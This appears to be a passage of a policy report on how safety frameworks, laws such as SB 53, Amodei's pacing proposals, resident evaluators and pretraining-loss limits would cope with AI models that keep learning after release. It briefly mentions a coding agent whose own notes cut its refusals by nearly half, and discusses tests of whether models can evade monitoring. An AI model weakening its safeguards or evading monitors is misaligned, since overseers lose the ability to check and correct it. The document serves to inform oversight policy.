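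### What prompts a new evaluation at AI companies

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, these frameworks also set out how and when a company will test for such capabilities. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

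| Framework | What prompts a new assessment or report | Would gradual learning prompt one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Four times more effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Yes, after six months, if learning from use counts as fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months | Yes, if the report covers the system as it is now |
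| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain, or a change in deployment that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Only if the company notices the gain or the change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The first release of a new frontier model, then any version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Only if the company notices the improvement |

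Switching on continual learning would probably count as a change in deployment under OpenAI's framework, so it should trigger an assessment at the start. What the system learned afterwards might not trigger another. The companies would also need to compare each version with the last one they assessed, rather than the previous day's version.

Rules that require checks for new capabilities can miss weakened safeguards. For example, a capability test might have found nothing unusual in the coding agent whose notes cut its refusals by nearly half.

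*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by setting an upper bound on a model's risk. For a model that keeps learning after release, the company would also have to show that nothing the model had learned since it was tested could have raised the risk.

### Should regulation be tied to release?

Patel argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that it would be a mistake to lock in AI safety regulation now. Many proposals assume that a company trains a model, checks it and then releases it. If the base model updates every day from millions of work sessions, there will no longer be a clear point between training and release. Patel also says that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, so a law written today could entrench methods that no longer work. If governments want safety evaluations,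 Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies.

The argument about release is strong, but it isn't a reason to wait. A legislature could require quarterly inspections now and let an agency choose the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests duties that don't depend on a release date. Developers could log what a system learns, retest it when it has moved too far from its evaluated state, and let regulators monitor its behaviour continuously. None of these ideas is fully developed, and a law that fixed today's measure of how far a system has moved could become outdated as quickly as Patel fears. A duty to log and retest would probably last longer than any particular test.

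California's SB 53, signed in 2025, already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It also requires them to publish reports when they release a new or "substantially modified" model.

Periodic inspection can also leave a dangerous change undetected for weeks. If the change is equally likely on any day, a quarterly inspection will find it about 45 days late on average, and a monthly one about 15. A new base model can bring a large change in a single day, so a check before its release would still be useful. Scheduled inspections would then deal with gradual change, and a serious incident could trigger an extra one.

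### Amodei's proposals and resident evaluators

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, although the Democrats take control of Congress in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced development.

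Under the proposal that Parekh (2026) summarises in the newsletter *AI*, companies would assess every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. The companies' initial assessments would not cover what a system learned later. The government's power to test and block could be used to address later learning if the law counted learning from use as training and let officials re-examine a system at any time.

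The speed limit would be the hardest to apply to a system that keeps updating. Amodei wants a company to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps improve the next one, and Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. If every update counted as a new model, a system that updated every five hours would never finish the wait. But if updates didn't count, a model that finished its wait in January could keep getting better at AI research all year without another wait.

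The law could instead restart the wait whenever a system's capability had risen by a set amount since its last assessment. On Anthropic's capability index, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5, and an unreleased model from November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Both gains would have exceeded a four-point limit. A system that gained 0.1 points a day through learning would reach that limit after 40 days. The tester would have to examine the system with its memories, not a fresh copy.

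Amodei prefers to limit the overall pace by blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. Such capability thresholds have the same requirement, because a system could cross one months after passing a test.

Resident evaluators are the most promising of these proposals for a system that keeps changing, because they don't have to wait for a release. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Evaluators with this access could compare versions, read update logs and ask why a safeguard had weakened.

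They would see much less of what customers' copies had learned, especially from notes that stay on customers' own machines. Six people also could not follow thousands of separately trained assistants, so they would need to sample the assistants, with the customers' permission. The arrangement is currently voluntary, and Amodei wants the law to require it.

Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety. Continual learning would complicate such cases because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, it may be unclear whether the original training, later learning or both caused the harm. Detailed update logs would help courts as well as regulators.

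### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed another way to set the pace. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends that companies compare models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training, called pretraining. The measure, pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the average of

−log p(next token),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Companies would agree on limits, based on this and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data.

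The measure can give early warning of a more capable model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and adds a great deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

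| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open models with the same pretraining loss improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

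Learning during deployment happens after pretraining, so the limit would not cover it. Measuring the loss again later would not solve this, because notes would not affect the loss and learning one firm's build system would hardly help a model predict general text. In addition, OpenAI's test data comes from its own codebase. An internal assistant that trained on its work there could get better at predicting this data only because it had learned how OpenAI writes code.

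Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can strengthen misbehaviour. The limit might also encourage companies to train more on customers' reactions, which would be another way to improve a model without crossing it.

Kaplan also worries that companies could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for it. Anthropic therefore proposes keeping the loss as an early warning and adding tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring. It also proposes measuring how much AI speeds up research and how involved people remain. These tests and measures could detect learning during deployment if testers repeated them on the systems in use.

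One commenter on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, would rather cap computing power, because a limit on finished models lets companies keep accumulating better algorithms. A cap could include the computation a company uses for learning from deployment, but it would measure the amount of training, and a small update can matter more than a large one.

Existing laws have the same problem. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less, according to 机器之心. The law counts later training towards the total. A model that started at 6 × 10²⁵ and used 10²³ operations a day to learn from its work would therefore reach the threshold after 400 days, whether or not it had become more dangerous.
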